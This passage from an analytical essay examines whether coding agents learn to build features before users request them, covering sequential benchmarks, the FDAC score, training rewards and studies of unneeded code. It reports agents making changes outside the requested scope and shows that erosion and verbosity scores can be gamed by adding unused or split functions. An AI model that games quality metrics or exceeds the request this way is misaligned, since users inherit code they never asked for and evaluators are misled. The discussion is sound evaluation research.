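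He also advised people who want to contribute a problem to start from a tool they like and would want to see cloned. An agent that recognises the original tool can then predict later requests from its features. For example, the code_search problem is inspired by ast-grep, a program that searches code by its grammatical structure. The problem's later checkpoints add structural patterns and automatic fixes, both of which ast-grep has. This kind of prediction draws on knowledge of real software, but it works only if the user wants a copy of that software. A user who needs a small search tool may never ask for most of what ast-grep does.

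Some themes seem to recur across the SlopCodeBench problems. Orlanski and colleagues' summaries list the design decisions that each problem is meant to stress. For ten of the 36 problems, the list includes support for several formats, languages, operating systems, storage systems or service providers. An agent could learn from this to put an interface around anything that might have a second version. The summaries don't show whether a problem requires this variety from the first checkpoint or adds it later, so we can't tell from them how often that habit would help.

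Requests in these benchmarks also mostly add to earlier ones. In both SlopCodeBench and FeatureLoop, earlier requirements stay in force, and every FeatureLoop stage has to add at least one requirement group. Real users also drop features and ask for one thing to replace another. Feng and colleagues mention another benchmark, EvoCode-Bench, that includes conflicting requests and requests that replace earlier ones. When requirements only accumulate, an agent never has to remove a general structure that no longer has a purpose.

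Wang and colleagues avoid invented requests, and they criticise handwritten stages for not following the way a feature actually grew. But they had to select related changes from the histories they used. They first tried splitting a single feature request into stages, but the stages were largely independent of one another. FeatureArc therefore keeps a chain of changes only if every stage extends the same user-visible feature. A reviewing model removes unrelated work from the chain and adds extensions that the search missed. On average, a later stage shares 54.3% of the files it changes with earlier stages.

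An agent in FeatureArc can therefore be certain that the next request will extend the feature it has just built. In the original project, developers may have done other work between two extensions, and any code prepared for the second would have made that work harder. The benchmark leaves out the work in between, so it understates the cost of carry even though every extension in it is real.

FeatureLoop's requests are less uniform. Feng and colleagues found that in 32 of the 147 later groups, the new request shared only the project or product with the preceding one. For example, a task for 1Panel, a server management tool, combines a check on web-server modules with a function for formatting lengths of time. An agent would gain little on such a task from expecting the next request to resemble the last.

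For FeatureLoop, however, Feng and colleagues searched each project's later public history and removed candidate requests whose complete behaviour was already there, so that agents couldn't copy an existing solution. The remaining requests are for things that users wanted but the project had not fully built in the period searched. An agent that learns to expect them could be preparing for work that maintainers tend to postpone or reject.

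### Whether code_search should prepare for more languages

Code_search is a difficult case because its first specification contains evidence both for and against predicting a later change. It permits exactly two kinds of rule and requires the program to ignore every file that doesn't end in .py. But each rule can include a "languages" list, which accepts only "python", and every match in the output must have a "language" field, whose value is always "python". Neither field is useful while there is only one language, which suggests that whoever designed the format expected more languages.

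This is a reasonable inference from the specification, but nothing indicates which languages will be added or what their rules will be. An agent that guessed JavaScript and started searching .js files would violate the current specification. The second request also contains a change that would have been hard to guess. A rule without a languages list applies to Python at the first checkpoint, but to Python, JavaScript and C++ from the second checkpoint on. Under FeatureLoop's rubric, guessing a default of this type would be high-risk because users' existing rules depend on it.

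The specifications only partly support Orlanski and colleagues' recommendation of an extensible parser interface at the first checkpoint. A parser works out the grammatical structure of code, and the tool doesn't need one until the third checkpoint. Before that, it searches for exact text or regular expressions, so it can treat a file in any language as a sequence of characters.

To meet the second request, the program has to recognise nine more file extensions, note the language of each file and skip the rules that don't apply. The agent would only need to add nine rows and a filter if the first version had a small table linking .py to Python. If "python" was instead written in several places, the agent would have to find and change them, which is some extra work but much less than rewriting the program.

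If the agent had written a parser interface at the first checkpoint, there would have been no parser to implement it. The agent would have had to guess what parsers should provide, before learning that the third request requires placeholders, the text each one matched and every position where it occurred. At the third checkpoint, the tool has to parse three languages at once, so the agent can design the interface around known needs.

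Orlanski and colleagues may mean something looser by a parser interface, such as keeping everything that depends on the language in one place. That advice would be sound, and it wouldn't conflict with YAGNI. They also print part of a solution from the fifth checkpoint, in which one function has grown to 117 lines. The language is just one of its arguments, and its main branches handle different kinds of rule, such as exact text, regular expressions and structural patterns. In this example, at least, the trouble came from adding each new kind of rule to the same function, and a language interface at the start would not have prevented it.

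People familiar with well-known code search tools probably overestimate the chance that such a tool will need to support more languages. Tools such as ast-grep support many, but they became well known partly because they serve many kinds of users. Scripts that only ever searched Python files for one team are easy to overlook.

The specification therefore justifies the table of file extensions, but a full parser interface at the first checkpoint is speculation. The interface may not improve the benchmark result, because it saves little work at the second checkpoint and an agent can build a better one at the third. In that case it would be wasted effort rather than change overfitting. A few changes to the case would alter this judgement.

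| Version of the first request | Evidence for more languages | Sensible first design |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Two fields with only one permitted value | A table of file extensions |
| Text search, without the two fields | General experience only | A direct check for .py, or the table |
| Text search, and the user plans to add JavaScript next month | A stated plan | The table, since text search still needs no parser |
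| Structural search of Python code, with the two fields | The same two fields | A boundary between the search and the Python parser |
| Structural search for a company that uses only Python, without the two fields | Almost none | Direct use of the Python parser |

The stated plan makes more languages much more likely than in the original case, but it doesn't change the design, because text search needs so little preparation. Moving structural search into the first request does change the design, because code that relies on one parser's names for the parts of a program could spread through the whole tool and could take a lot of work to separate later. The two fields are no stronger evidence than before, but avoiding that work may now be enough reason to act on them.

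In the last row, the retrofit would take just as much work, but there is almost no reason to expect it. Suppose the agent has trained on a benchmark where search tools nearly always have to support more languages later, and it builds the boundary for this company anyway. The boundary would save work on the benchmark, but the company would have to maintain it without benefiting from it. This is change overfitting, because the agent prepares for other languages when the request gives it no reason to expect them.

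The two fields in the original specification make the distinction less clear. Their author was planning a problem with five checkpoints and may have included the fields with later requests already in mind. In ordinary work, a field with one permitted value might come from a plan the company later dropped, or from a format someone copied from another program. An agent could learn from a benchmark that such fields almost always gain more values. It would then appear to be reading the specification carefully, but its confidence that a field will gain values would come from how the benchmark's problems were written.

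## How scoring and training can reward building before the request

Whether an agent comes to rely on a benchmark's predictable requirement changes depends on what its developers reward. If a score accounted for every problem that unneeded code causes, building a feature before it was requested would raise the score only when it saved work overall. Coding benchmarks usually account for only some of these problems, and each one they leave out makes building early look better.

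### The costs a score leaves out

In the worked example of the break-even rule, building a capability early takes 2 units of work, carrying it for five steps takes 1, and removing it after a wrong guess takes 1. Adding it later takes 5. Building early therefore takes less work on average if the change has more than a two-thirds chance of arriving, but this threshold falls when a score leaves out some of the work.

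| Costs of building early that the score counts | Calculation | Chance needed for building early to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Building, carrying and removing | 4 / 6 | 67% |
| Building and carrying | 3 / 5 | 60% |
| Building and removing | 3 / 6 | 50% |
| Building only | 2 / 5 | 40% |
| None | 0 / 5 | Any chance above zero |

Suppose the change has a 50% chance of arriving. Counting everything, building early takes 3.5 units on average and waiting takes 2.5. A score that ignores carrying and removal counts only 2 units for building early and still counts 2.5 for waiting. The agent therefore scores half a unit better by building early, even though this takes its user one more unit on average.

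If building is free as well, even a one-in-a-hundred guess pays, and an agent might as well prepare for every change it can think of. But this assumes that the score still counts the work of adding the capability later. Many benchmarks record only whether the tests pass, so they ignore that work too unless the agent runs out of time. Preparation then affects the score only by preventing or causing mistakes. Let a be the increase in the chance of passing a later checkpoint if the expected change arrives, and let b be the number of passes the agent can expect to lose elsewhere because of the extra code. With p again the chance that the change arrives, preparing raises the expected score when

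pa > b

If a is 0.10 and b is 0.01, preparing for a change raises the expected score whenever that change has more than a 10% chance of arriving. Nobody appears to have measured a or b for a real agent. For small changes, a may be close to zero, since agents in two of the studies described earlier did about as well on their own code, once it had passed its tests, as on developers' code. Bugs caused by unused code count towards b, but the time a user spends reading, reviewing and deleting that code doesn't.

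### A score that rewards early delivery

FeatureLoop has a score that directly rewards an agent for behaviour that works before anyone requests it. Feng and colleagues call it feedback-discounted agent completion, or FDAC. It gives each stage of a task a weight:

- 1 if the first request works after the agent's first response, or if a later requirement already works before the user asks for it
- 0.5 if a later requirement works right after the request
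- 0.2 if it works after one correction, and 0.08 if it works after two
- 0 if it still doesn't work after two corrections

The score for a task with n stages is

FDAC = S × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

where the q's are the stage weights. S is 1 if the final program meets every requirement and preserves the project's original behaviour, and 0 otherwise. The geometric mean keeps long tasks from scoring lower merely because they multiply more weights together. These are the scores for some successful three-stage runs:

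| What happens at the two later stages | Weights | FDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Both work right after the request | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.63 |
| One works before the request, the other right after it | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Both work before the request | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| One works before the request, the other after one correction | 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.58 |
| One works right after the request, the other after one correction | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.46 |

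An agent that meets every request on the first attempt, but never anticipates one, scores 0.71 on a two-stage task and 0.55 on an eight-stage task. To score higher, it has to build things before the user asks for them. Each correct guess multiplies the score by 1.41 on a two-stage task, 1.26 on a three-stage task and 1.09 on an eight-stage task, so a correct guess raises the score more on shorter tasks.

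The formula has no term for unused code. An agent that builds the two features the user will request, plus ten that nobody will request, still scores 1 if all the tests pass.

Extra code lowers the score only if it causes a failure. In a three-stage run, one correct guess raises the score from 0.63 to 0.79, but if the extra code also forces a correction at the other stage, the score falls to 0.58, so an agent has some reason to be careful. A guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score as long as the extra code adds less than about a 2.5% chance of ruining the run. If the guess has a 50% chance of being right, that limit rises to about 11.5%.

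FDAC gives credit only for behaviour that passes the tests, so an agent gets no credit when it builds an interface for a feature that doesn't exist yet. The interface can still help later if it lets the agent meet the request without a correction, which raises that stage's weight from 0.2 to 0.5. That multiplies the weight by 2.5, while finishing the feature early only doubles it, from 0.5 to 1.

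Feng and colleagues chose weights that favor early completion with fewer follow-up messages. They want to know how much guidance an agent needs to complete its program, and repeated follow-ups do burden the user. This preference makes sense for unfinished work such as the Excalidraw menu options. But every later requirement in FeatureLoop comes from a fixed list that the researchers wrote in advance, so a correct guess always saves a message. In ordinary use, some of the same guesses would produce features the user never wanted.

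A separate measure in the same benchmark, proactive contract coverage, counts early delivery only for the 16 requirement groups that were safe to build early according to the audit. FDAC, by contrast, gives lucky guesses and justified ones the same weight. The coverage measure also doesn't count features that the agent built but nobody requested, so it measures how often agents take justified opportunities but not how often they overreach.

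### How often models delivered early

Feng and colleagues tested 12 models, all released or updated between July and September 2026. In one set of 732 runs, users made requests in stages without reporting failures. The first request worked in 75.3% of the runs, either at the start or after the agent's first response. The first delivery already met every later requirement in only 14 runs (1.9%).

Nine of the 14 came from a task for the charting library ECharts, and the other five came from a task for the typesetting program Typst. In tasks where at least one later requirement depended on new information, none of the 540 runs managed it. Only one Typst task has no such requirement, so the five Typst successes must have come from it. Its single later requirement was predictable, but the audit rated building it early as high-risk. FDAC would give those five early deliveries full credit.

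When users also reported failures, 4.5% of later requirement groups already worked before the user requested them. Agents received an average of 2.27 new requests per task out of a possible 2.39, so anticipation saved about one message in every eight tasks. The average number of new requests varied little between models, from 2.23 to 2.36 per task, but corrections ranged from 1.87 to 4.03. The differences in FDAC between these models therefore come mostly from whether they finished the task and how many corrections they needed.

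Proactive coverage varied more between models. GPT-5.6 Sol had built the behaviour early in 6 of 16 cases, GPT-6 Astra in 5 of 15, and Hy3 in none of 14. These samples are too small to rank the models. The overall rate also depends heavily on a few groups that the audit marked as mixed. Without them, it falls from 24.6% to 18.3%.

A low rate of early delivery doesn't prove that the agents were holding back, because some may have tried to build the behaviour early and failed. When users requested behaviour from the 16 groups, the agents got it right at the first attempt only half the time, compared with 77.3% for groups that depended on new information. The first figure leaves out some of the easier cases, which the agents had already delivered early.

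Feng and colleagues tested existing models and did not train any of them to raise FDAC, so the results are best read as a baseline. The weights create an incentive to build ahead, but there is no evidence yet of how a model would respond to training on them.

### Indirect credit in SlopCodeBench

SlopCodeBench gives no direct credit for early work. Orlanski and colleagues never test a checkpoint for later requirements, so adding JavaScript support at the first checkpoint of code_search doesn't help a solution pass more tests and may make it fail one.

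Early structure can help only at later checkpoints, and mainly by preventing mistakes. The average checkpoint takes between 2.4 and 31.4 minutes of the two hours allowed, depending on the model, and the benchmark doesn't limit spending or the number of steps. Most agents therefore have plenty of time for a rewrite and lose passes only if it goes wrong.

Extra behaviour can also raise the score at the current checkpoint if a hidden test covers a case the request doesn't state. Code that looks like preparation for a later request may therefore be an attempt to satisfy the current one.

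Orlanski and colleagues measure code quality separately and do not show the agent the results. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Neither directly measures whether a requirement needs the code, and because both are shares, adding unused code can improve both scores.

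Erosion is the share of a program's total complexity that lies in complex functions. Each function's complexity is the number of paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. If a program's total is 100 and its complex functions account for 70, its erosion is 70%. Adding ten unused functions, each with four lines and no branches, would add 2 per function, raising the total to 120 and lowering erosion to 58%. Verbosity would also fall, as long as the new lines didn't duplicate other code or match the patterns that verbosity counts. A developer who trained an agent on these measures could end up encouraging it to add small, tidy extension points that nobody needs.

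Scoring only by pass rate gives developers a reason to drop prompts that ask for better code. Such prompts reduced verbosity in the agents' first versions by up to 34.8%, but they lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points and raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

### What training on single requests rewards

An agent can learn a preference from a score through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, the reward for a coding task is 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. These tasks end after one request, so preparing for another can't raise the reward, but unneeded code doesn't lower it either as long as the tests pass.

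Two attempts can both pass while one of them adds unnecessary complexity or changes code outside the requested scope. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) addresses this by having another agent inspect the passing attempts, run checks and rank them by quality. *Option-GRPO* (2026) instead adds small bonuses to the reward for avoiding redundant code, keeping the interface minimal and not rewriting what a library already provides. Developers can use either method to discourage extra code, but neither measures how much work that code will add to later requests.

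Training a model on single requests can make its code changes much larger. In *When Requirements Interact*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 4,670 tasks, each with several requirements that constrain one another, and rewarded the models based on test results. They then used 100 other tasks of the same type to compare the models before and after training.

| Model | Changed lines per task | Tasks solved |
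|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 451 before, 3,632 after | 47.0% before, 52.0% after |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash-SFT | 350 before, 667 after | 59.0% before, 70.7% after |

After training, MiMo-V2.5 changed eight times as many lines and solved five percentage points more tasks. The other model's solve rate rose by more than twice as much, while its changes only about doubled in size. Cai and colleagues attribute the larger changes to restructuring across files to satisfy interacting requirements. They did not check how many of the added lines the tasks needed, so the figures don't establish that the models were building for imagined future requirements.

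Some of the growth in code may be unrelated to requirements. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes two training effects that could contribute to verbose code. When people's preferences supply the reward, models can raise it by writing longer responses. One common reinforcement learning method is also biased towards length, especially in wrong answers. The review found no direct measurement of whether wordier reasoning leads to wordier code. An agent can write too much without training on a sequence of requests, so long code alone is poor evidence of change overfitting.

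### When the reward covers the whole sequence

An agent can learn a benchmark's usual changes through reinforcement learning only if later results affect how training treats its earlier actions. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task with five checkpoints. Four attempts start by building an interface and pass four checkpoints each, while the other four skip the interface and pass three each. The average is 3.5, so the attempts with the interface score half a point above it. If training credits each attempt as a whole, it makes every action in those four attempts more likely, including building the interface.

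This can happen even if the model never sees a later request in advance. If most training tasks go on to add a second format or language, the same comparison will repeatedly favour the interface. Training on each checkpoint separately, using only its own result, removes this effect because the interface then gets no credit for passes at later checkpoints.

*MIMESIS* (2026) built a simulated user, froze it, and trained an agent on complete conversations with it, comparing groups of conversations by their task rewards. A coding agent could train the same way on a series of requests, and it might then learn the simulated user's habits along with general skill.

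Training with a certain kind of user doesn't always make an agent better at serving that kind, however. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports experiments that trained tool-using agents with simulated users and varied how much of each user's reply reached the agent. Under several training schedules, agents trained with less informative users served such users no better than agents trained with informative ones. The comparison with coding is limited because these agents needed the withheld information to earn the reward, whereas a coding agent that expects a second format can act on that expectation without further information.

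Two recent projects train coding models on sequences of requests, but both use imitation, which teaches a model to reproduce recorded work. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes 10,175 chains of real pull requests, which are changes that developers proposed to a project. Each chain comes from a different project and lists pull requests in the order developers opened them, with a median of 113 per chain.

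The K2 Team gave these requests one at a time to an existing model, which worked in a fresh session each time but kept the code from its earlier turns. Each run had 3 to 27 turns. The team then joined each run's sessions into a single training conversation, producing about 7 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process).

The model that did this work saw only the current request and a summary of the earlier ones. A separate step used the next request to write that summary, but only after the earlier code was finished, and the team removed the summaries from the training data. A model that copies these sessions therefore has no examples of code written with knowledge of the next request. The team also kept turns that stopped before the task was finished, so the data does not specifically favor early designs that helped later. Because the chains come from project histories,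 their order reflects real work better than an invented order would, although successive requests may be barely related.

In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to training for a sequential benchmark. They rebuilt workspaces from recordings of earlier agents and had a language model play a user who makes up to six follow-up requests. Some requests add a feature, some report a failure, and some override an earlier requirement. Each round has its own tests, which the coding agent can't see. The 3,079 sessions the researchers kept average 4.51 rounds, and 69.6% include a failure that the agent later repaired.

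The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on these sessions and a larger set of single requests. They tested it on the second version of *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), whose first version has 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each. It scored 13.8 points higher than the same model without this training. In a separate comparison, adding the multi-round sessions raised the score from 18.4 to 21.0, so most of the improvement came from other training data.

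The smaller gain could come from better repair, better memory for earlier requirements or better guesses about what comes next, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The training sessions also contain the same broad kinds of change as the benchmark, including requests that override earlier ones. A higher score therefore doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of change it had not practised.

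No published experiment appears to train an agent on some kinds of requirement change and test it on others. The closest work uses single tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tests models tuned to fix SWE-bench-style issues on other coding tasks in Django, a web framework that also supplies SWE-bench tasks. It also trains models separately on code generation, completion and repair to see how well each skill transfers to the others. A similar experiment with sequential tasks could train one model on tasks that add formats and another on tasks that remove features, then test both models on both kinds.

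### Learning through prompts, tools and selection

A benchmark can shape an agent without changing the model, because developers can study the agent's failures and revise its harness, which is the instructions, tools and control code around the model. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) revised a coding agent's tools and control code while training the model with reinforcement learning. This worked better than keeping the early versions of the tools and code.

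*CoEvoBench* (2026) gives a detailed example of how much such revisions can matter. A language model acted as the researcher and improved an agent for AppWorld, a benchmark set in simulated everyday apps. With one harness, training raised the agent's result from 30 to 35 of 51 tasks. The researcher then added tools for attachments, file paths and contacts. With those tools, the untrained model solved 38 tasks and the trained one only 34. After more data and longer training sequences were used, the trained model regained the lead, by four tasks.

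These 51 tasks guided the development decisions, and the final versions were tested on a separate set. Testing on separate tasks helps detect tools that fit only the development tasks, but it can't detect a habit that suits the whole benchmark if both sets share the same regularities.

One sentence in the prompt could be enough to make an agent build for a sequential benchmark's later requests before they arrive. After seeing an agent struggle to add a second language, a developer might tell it to put an interface around anything that could have several versions. SlopCodeBench erases the conversation between checkpoints, but a standing instruction would be included again at every one. Some agents also save lessons from their own work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, warns that the changes they retain may encode "mistaken generalizations from local experience".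 None of these sources documents a lesson about a benchmark's next request.

A company can select for building before the request without deliberately tuning for it. It may train several versions of a model, test them on a sequential benchmark and release the best one. If one version happens to build more interfaces and these raise its score, the company selects that habit too. The choice of test affects which model ranks first. In EvoCode-Bench, one agent scored best on single rounds, where the earlier work came from a reference solution, but ranked third when agents had to continue from their own code.

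A single comparison between two agents selects only weakly for a small advantage. If two agents each passed about 15% of SlopCodeBench's checkpoints, and the checkpoints were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because results within a problem depend on one another. Chance would often outweigh a habit that adds one point to the score, although repeated selection over many versions could still favour that habit.

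### Problems the model has already seen

A model may also have seen the exact problems in training, since SlopCodeBench's problems and EvoCode-Bench's data are public. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. Each of those problems is a single issue, so the case shows that public tasks can reach a model's training data, but not that a model has learned a sequence of changes.

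Memorising the schedule of changes in code_search would not help an agent on a new problem, but a general habit of expecting more languages would carry over to new problems and to its users' projects. Replacing the public problems with new ones would therefore remove the advantage of memorisation. The habit would still help if the new problems followed the same pattern.

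## How much unneeded code agents write, and what it costs

The incentives to build ahead matter more if agents already tend to write unneeded code. Several studies have looked for such code under labels like "slop", "bloat" and "over-editing", but they count different problems, most of which have little to do with preparing for later requests.

| Problem | Example in a search tool | Does it prepare for later requests? |
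|---|---|---|
| Speculative generality | A plug-in system with one plug-in | Yes |
| Unrequested feature | A command nobody asked for | Sometimes |
| Defensive code | A check for an error that can't occur | No |
| Duplication | The same file-reading code in three places | No |
| Verbose code | Five lines that one built-in function could replace | No |
| Tangled function | One function that handles every kind of rule | No |

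Change overfitting would show up mainly in the first row and perhaps in the second. An agent that copies code or puts everything into one function has often prepared too little for change.

### What verbosity and erosion count

The two quality measures in SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al.) mostly concern the last three rows. Verbosity depends on duplicated and wasteful lines, and erosion depends on functions with more than ten paths.

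The researchers based their list of wasteful patterns on code they had seen, best practices, and habits that programmers criticise on social media. One example is a variable used only once.

An unused extension point raises verbosity only if it duplicates something or matches a pattern, and it raises erosion only if it contains a function with more than ten paths. An interface with no code behind it contains no such function, so it doesn't raise erosion.

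An agent can also lower its erosion by splitting functions for no good reason. Suppose a program's only function with more than ten paths has 12 paths and 36 lines, which gives it a complexity of 12 × √36 = 72, and the other functions have a total complexity of 28. Erosion is then 72%. If the agent splits that function into an abstract class and a single subclass, with 6 paths in one and 7 in the other, neither part has more than ten paths and erosion falls to zero, just as it would after a sensible split.

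A programmer who avoids speculative generality can get a worse verbosity score. If they copy the Python code to handle JavaScript, and wait for a third language before deciding what the versions have in common, their program is more verbose in the meantime. Hugging Face's transformers library, at 0.45, is one of the most verbose human projects that Orlanski and colleagues measured. Its score is high because each family of models has its own implementation, and these contain much of the same code.

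### Agents' code and human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues calculated both measures for 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They compared the latest version of each with 2,869 checkpoints of agent code.

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agent checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent checkpoint. Popularity made little difference, with average verbosity between 0.18 and 0.21 in all four groups based on number of GitHub stars.

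Agents' code also got worse faster than human code. Verbosity rose by 0.0144 per checkpoint, against a median of 0.0022 per step in the human repositories, and erosion rose by 0.0264 against 0.0053. But a human step is the gap between two sampled changes, which may be days or years apart, while an agent's step is one large request. The programs also differ, because no people wrote solutions to the SlopCodeBench problems. The gap in the averages is large enough to suggest a real difference in quality, but the ratio of the two rates means little.

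The growth in verbosity came almost entirely from copying. Duplication rose by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

In Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end it handled seven command-line options, each with two nearly identical branches for the two ways of typing it. The agent never wrote a shared helper. It generalised too little, even after it had seen the same need several times. If most agents in SlopCodeBench work this way, the benchmark's quality scores mainly reflect too little structure.

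### Prompts that ask for cleaner code

In a further experiment, Orlanski and colleagues gave three models different instructions. In the baseline prompt, they asked only for a program that met the specification. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they also asked for clean, documented code without oversized functions, and warned against bad habits such as unusual defensive checks, trivial wrappers and many helper functions. In the "plan-first" prompt, they kept the same warnings but told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

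| Model | Prompt | Strict pass rate | Core pass rate | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Baseline | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT 5.4 | Baseline | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| GPT 5.5 | Baseline | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
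| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.25 | 0.29 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5 wrote much cleaner code by both measures but passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. The experiment doesn't show whether it passed fewer because the prompt stopped it from building useful things in advance, since nobody measured how much unused flexibility the code contained under either prompt. The prompt doesn't mention future requirements, and its instruction to write smaller functions may have led the agent to add structure. Erosion fell by more than half, as it would if the agent spread complexity over more functions.

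The warning against defensive checks is another possible explanation. SlopCodeBench tests error handling at its checkpoints, and an agent that leaves out checks it considers excessive may fail those tests. The plan-first results fit this explanation, since all three models passed slightly more core tests than at baseline but had lower strict pass rates.

Chance may also account for some of the difference. The published list has one run for each model and prompt, and a gap of 5.6 points would be only about 1.7 standard errors if checkpoints were independent. Under the anti-slop prompt, one of the other two models lost 1.5 points and the other lost none.

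### Code length and the next checkpoint

Orlanski and colleagues also checked how well the state of the code at one checkpoint predicted the agent's results at the next.

| Measure of the existing code | Correlation with the next checkpoint's cost | Correlation with its pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Number of paths through the most complex function | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| Erosion | 0.17 | −0.02 |
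| Share of duplicated code | 0.11 | −0.04 |

Program length predicts cost better than any of the quality measures does, as we would expect if unused code makes later checkpoints more expensive. An agent in SlopCodeBench starts every checkpoint without its earlier conversation, so it has to reread the program, and a longer program takes more reading.

However, the correlation doesn't show how much of the cost comes from length, because a difficult problem both needs a longer program and makes the next request more expensive. The line count also includes code that the requirements need. Ten unused lines in the middle of a busy function probably hinder the agent more than a hundred in a file it never opens. The correlation of 0.50 therefore makes a cost of carry plausible for agents, but it doesn't give a value for c in the break-even rule.

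The weak correlations with pass rate matter for the incentive to build ahead. They suggest that any penalty for extra length is mostly a higher bill, with little effect on pass rates.

### Removing code to see what breaks

The most direct way to find unneeded code is to remove it and rerun the tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) did this for 7,660 successful changes by 18 models. The study split each change into blocks of neighbouring lines and restored one block at a time to its original state. A block counted as unneeded if the task's tests still passed. The study did the same with the human developers' solutions.

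On SWE-bench Verified, agents changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers, but most of the extra edits were to tests and documentation. In the code itself, 11.3% of agents' blocks were unneeded on average, compared with 13.6% of developers' blocks.

Tests miss some behaviour that users want, so the researchers had a language model write small programs to find out what each unneeded block did. How agents compared with developers depended on which behaviour the researchers counted as needed.

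| A block is needed if removing it ... | Unneeded in agents' code | Unneeded in developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| makes the tests fail, or loses behaviour that the developer's solution has | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| makes the tests fail, or changes any behaviour that the small programs detect | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The middle rule favours developers because it measures both agents and developers against what the developer chose to do. The last rule undercounts unneeded code for both, since it counts an unrequested feature as needed. Agents on this benchmark write some unneeded code, but the evidence doesn't establish that they write more of it than people.

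Of the 3,559 unneeded agent blocks that the researchers examined in this way, 45% changed the program's behaviour in a way the developer's solution did not, and only 11% had no detectable effect. An unused extension point would probably belong to that 11%, along with redundant checks.

But removal detects speculative generality only when the extra code is unused, so it misses designs that are more general than they need to be. Suppose an agent writes a general interface for programming languages and runs its Python search through it. Restoring the original code in that block would break the search, so Goel and colleagues would count the interface as needed, even though a simpler design would have met the same requirement.

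Goel and colleagues also used DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in which agents mostly add features. About 20% of the code blocks agents wrote for these tasks were unneeded, compared with 21.5% of the blocks developers wrote. Models that solved more of the tasks also left more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of 0.59, but on SWE-bench Verified the two were almost unrelated. Each DeepSWE task is a single request, so the extra code can't have helped by preparing for a later one. Stronger models may handle more cases than the tests cover, or they may just write more code.

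Deleting unneeded code can break working changes. When Goel and colleagues removed every block that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests required, they eliminated about two thirds of the unneeded code but broke 10.9% of the changes. Models that reviewed their own changes broke 1.8% of them but found only about a third of the unneeded code. The cost of removal in the break-even rule therefore includes this risk as well as the effort of deleting the code.

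### Where the extra code comes from

*TRIM* (2026) attributes unnecessary changes to trial and error, in which an agent edits and tests repeatedly and leaves remnants of failed attempts in the final version. Goel and colleagues found little sign of this in code. Debugging steps produced only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks (4%), while 83% came from steps in which the agent wrote its intended solution. Agents therefore wrote most of this code on purpose, though they may have done so out of caution, for tidiness or to prepare for the future.

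Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, come closest to separating these purposes. They took successful SWE-bench Verified solutions that were longer than the developers' and had two language models label each with one or more reasons for the extra length.

| Reason for the extra length | Share of longer solutions |
|---|---|
| Verbose code | About 60% |
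| Changes outside the request | 50–65% |
| Defensive code | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% |
| Over-engineering | About 10% |

The definition of over-engineering covers unrequested infrastructure for future extensions, but also needless classes and layers that weren't built for extension, so speculative generality would explain at most a tenth of the longer solutions. The true share may be higher, because the comparison excluded all newly created files, and an agent that builds a plug-in system would often put it in a new file. The tasks are also single issues in existing projects, where an agent makes fewer structural decisions than in an empty folder.

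Agents in other studies did unneeded work for different reasons. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. In one case, a user asked for a way to divide donations among several organisations, which the app could already do. Claude Opus found the relevant code but built the feature again, leaving the app with two versions. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked five models to refactor 60 codebases. All five kept editing after no further changes were needed, and most of the edits made the code longer without improving it. Claude Opus misjudged what already existed, and the models in the second study complied too readily. Neither result suggests that the agents expected a later request.

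### What reviewers delete and reject

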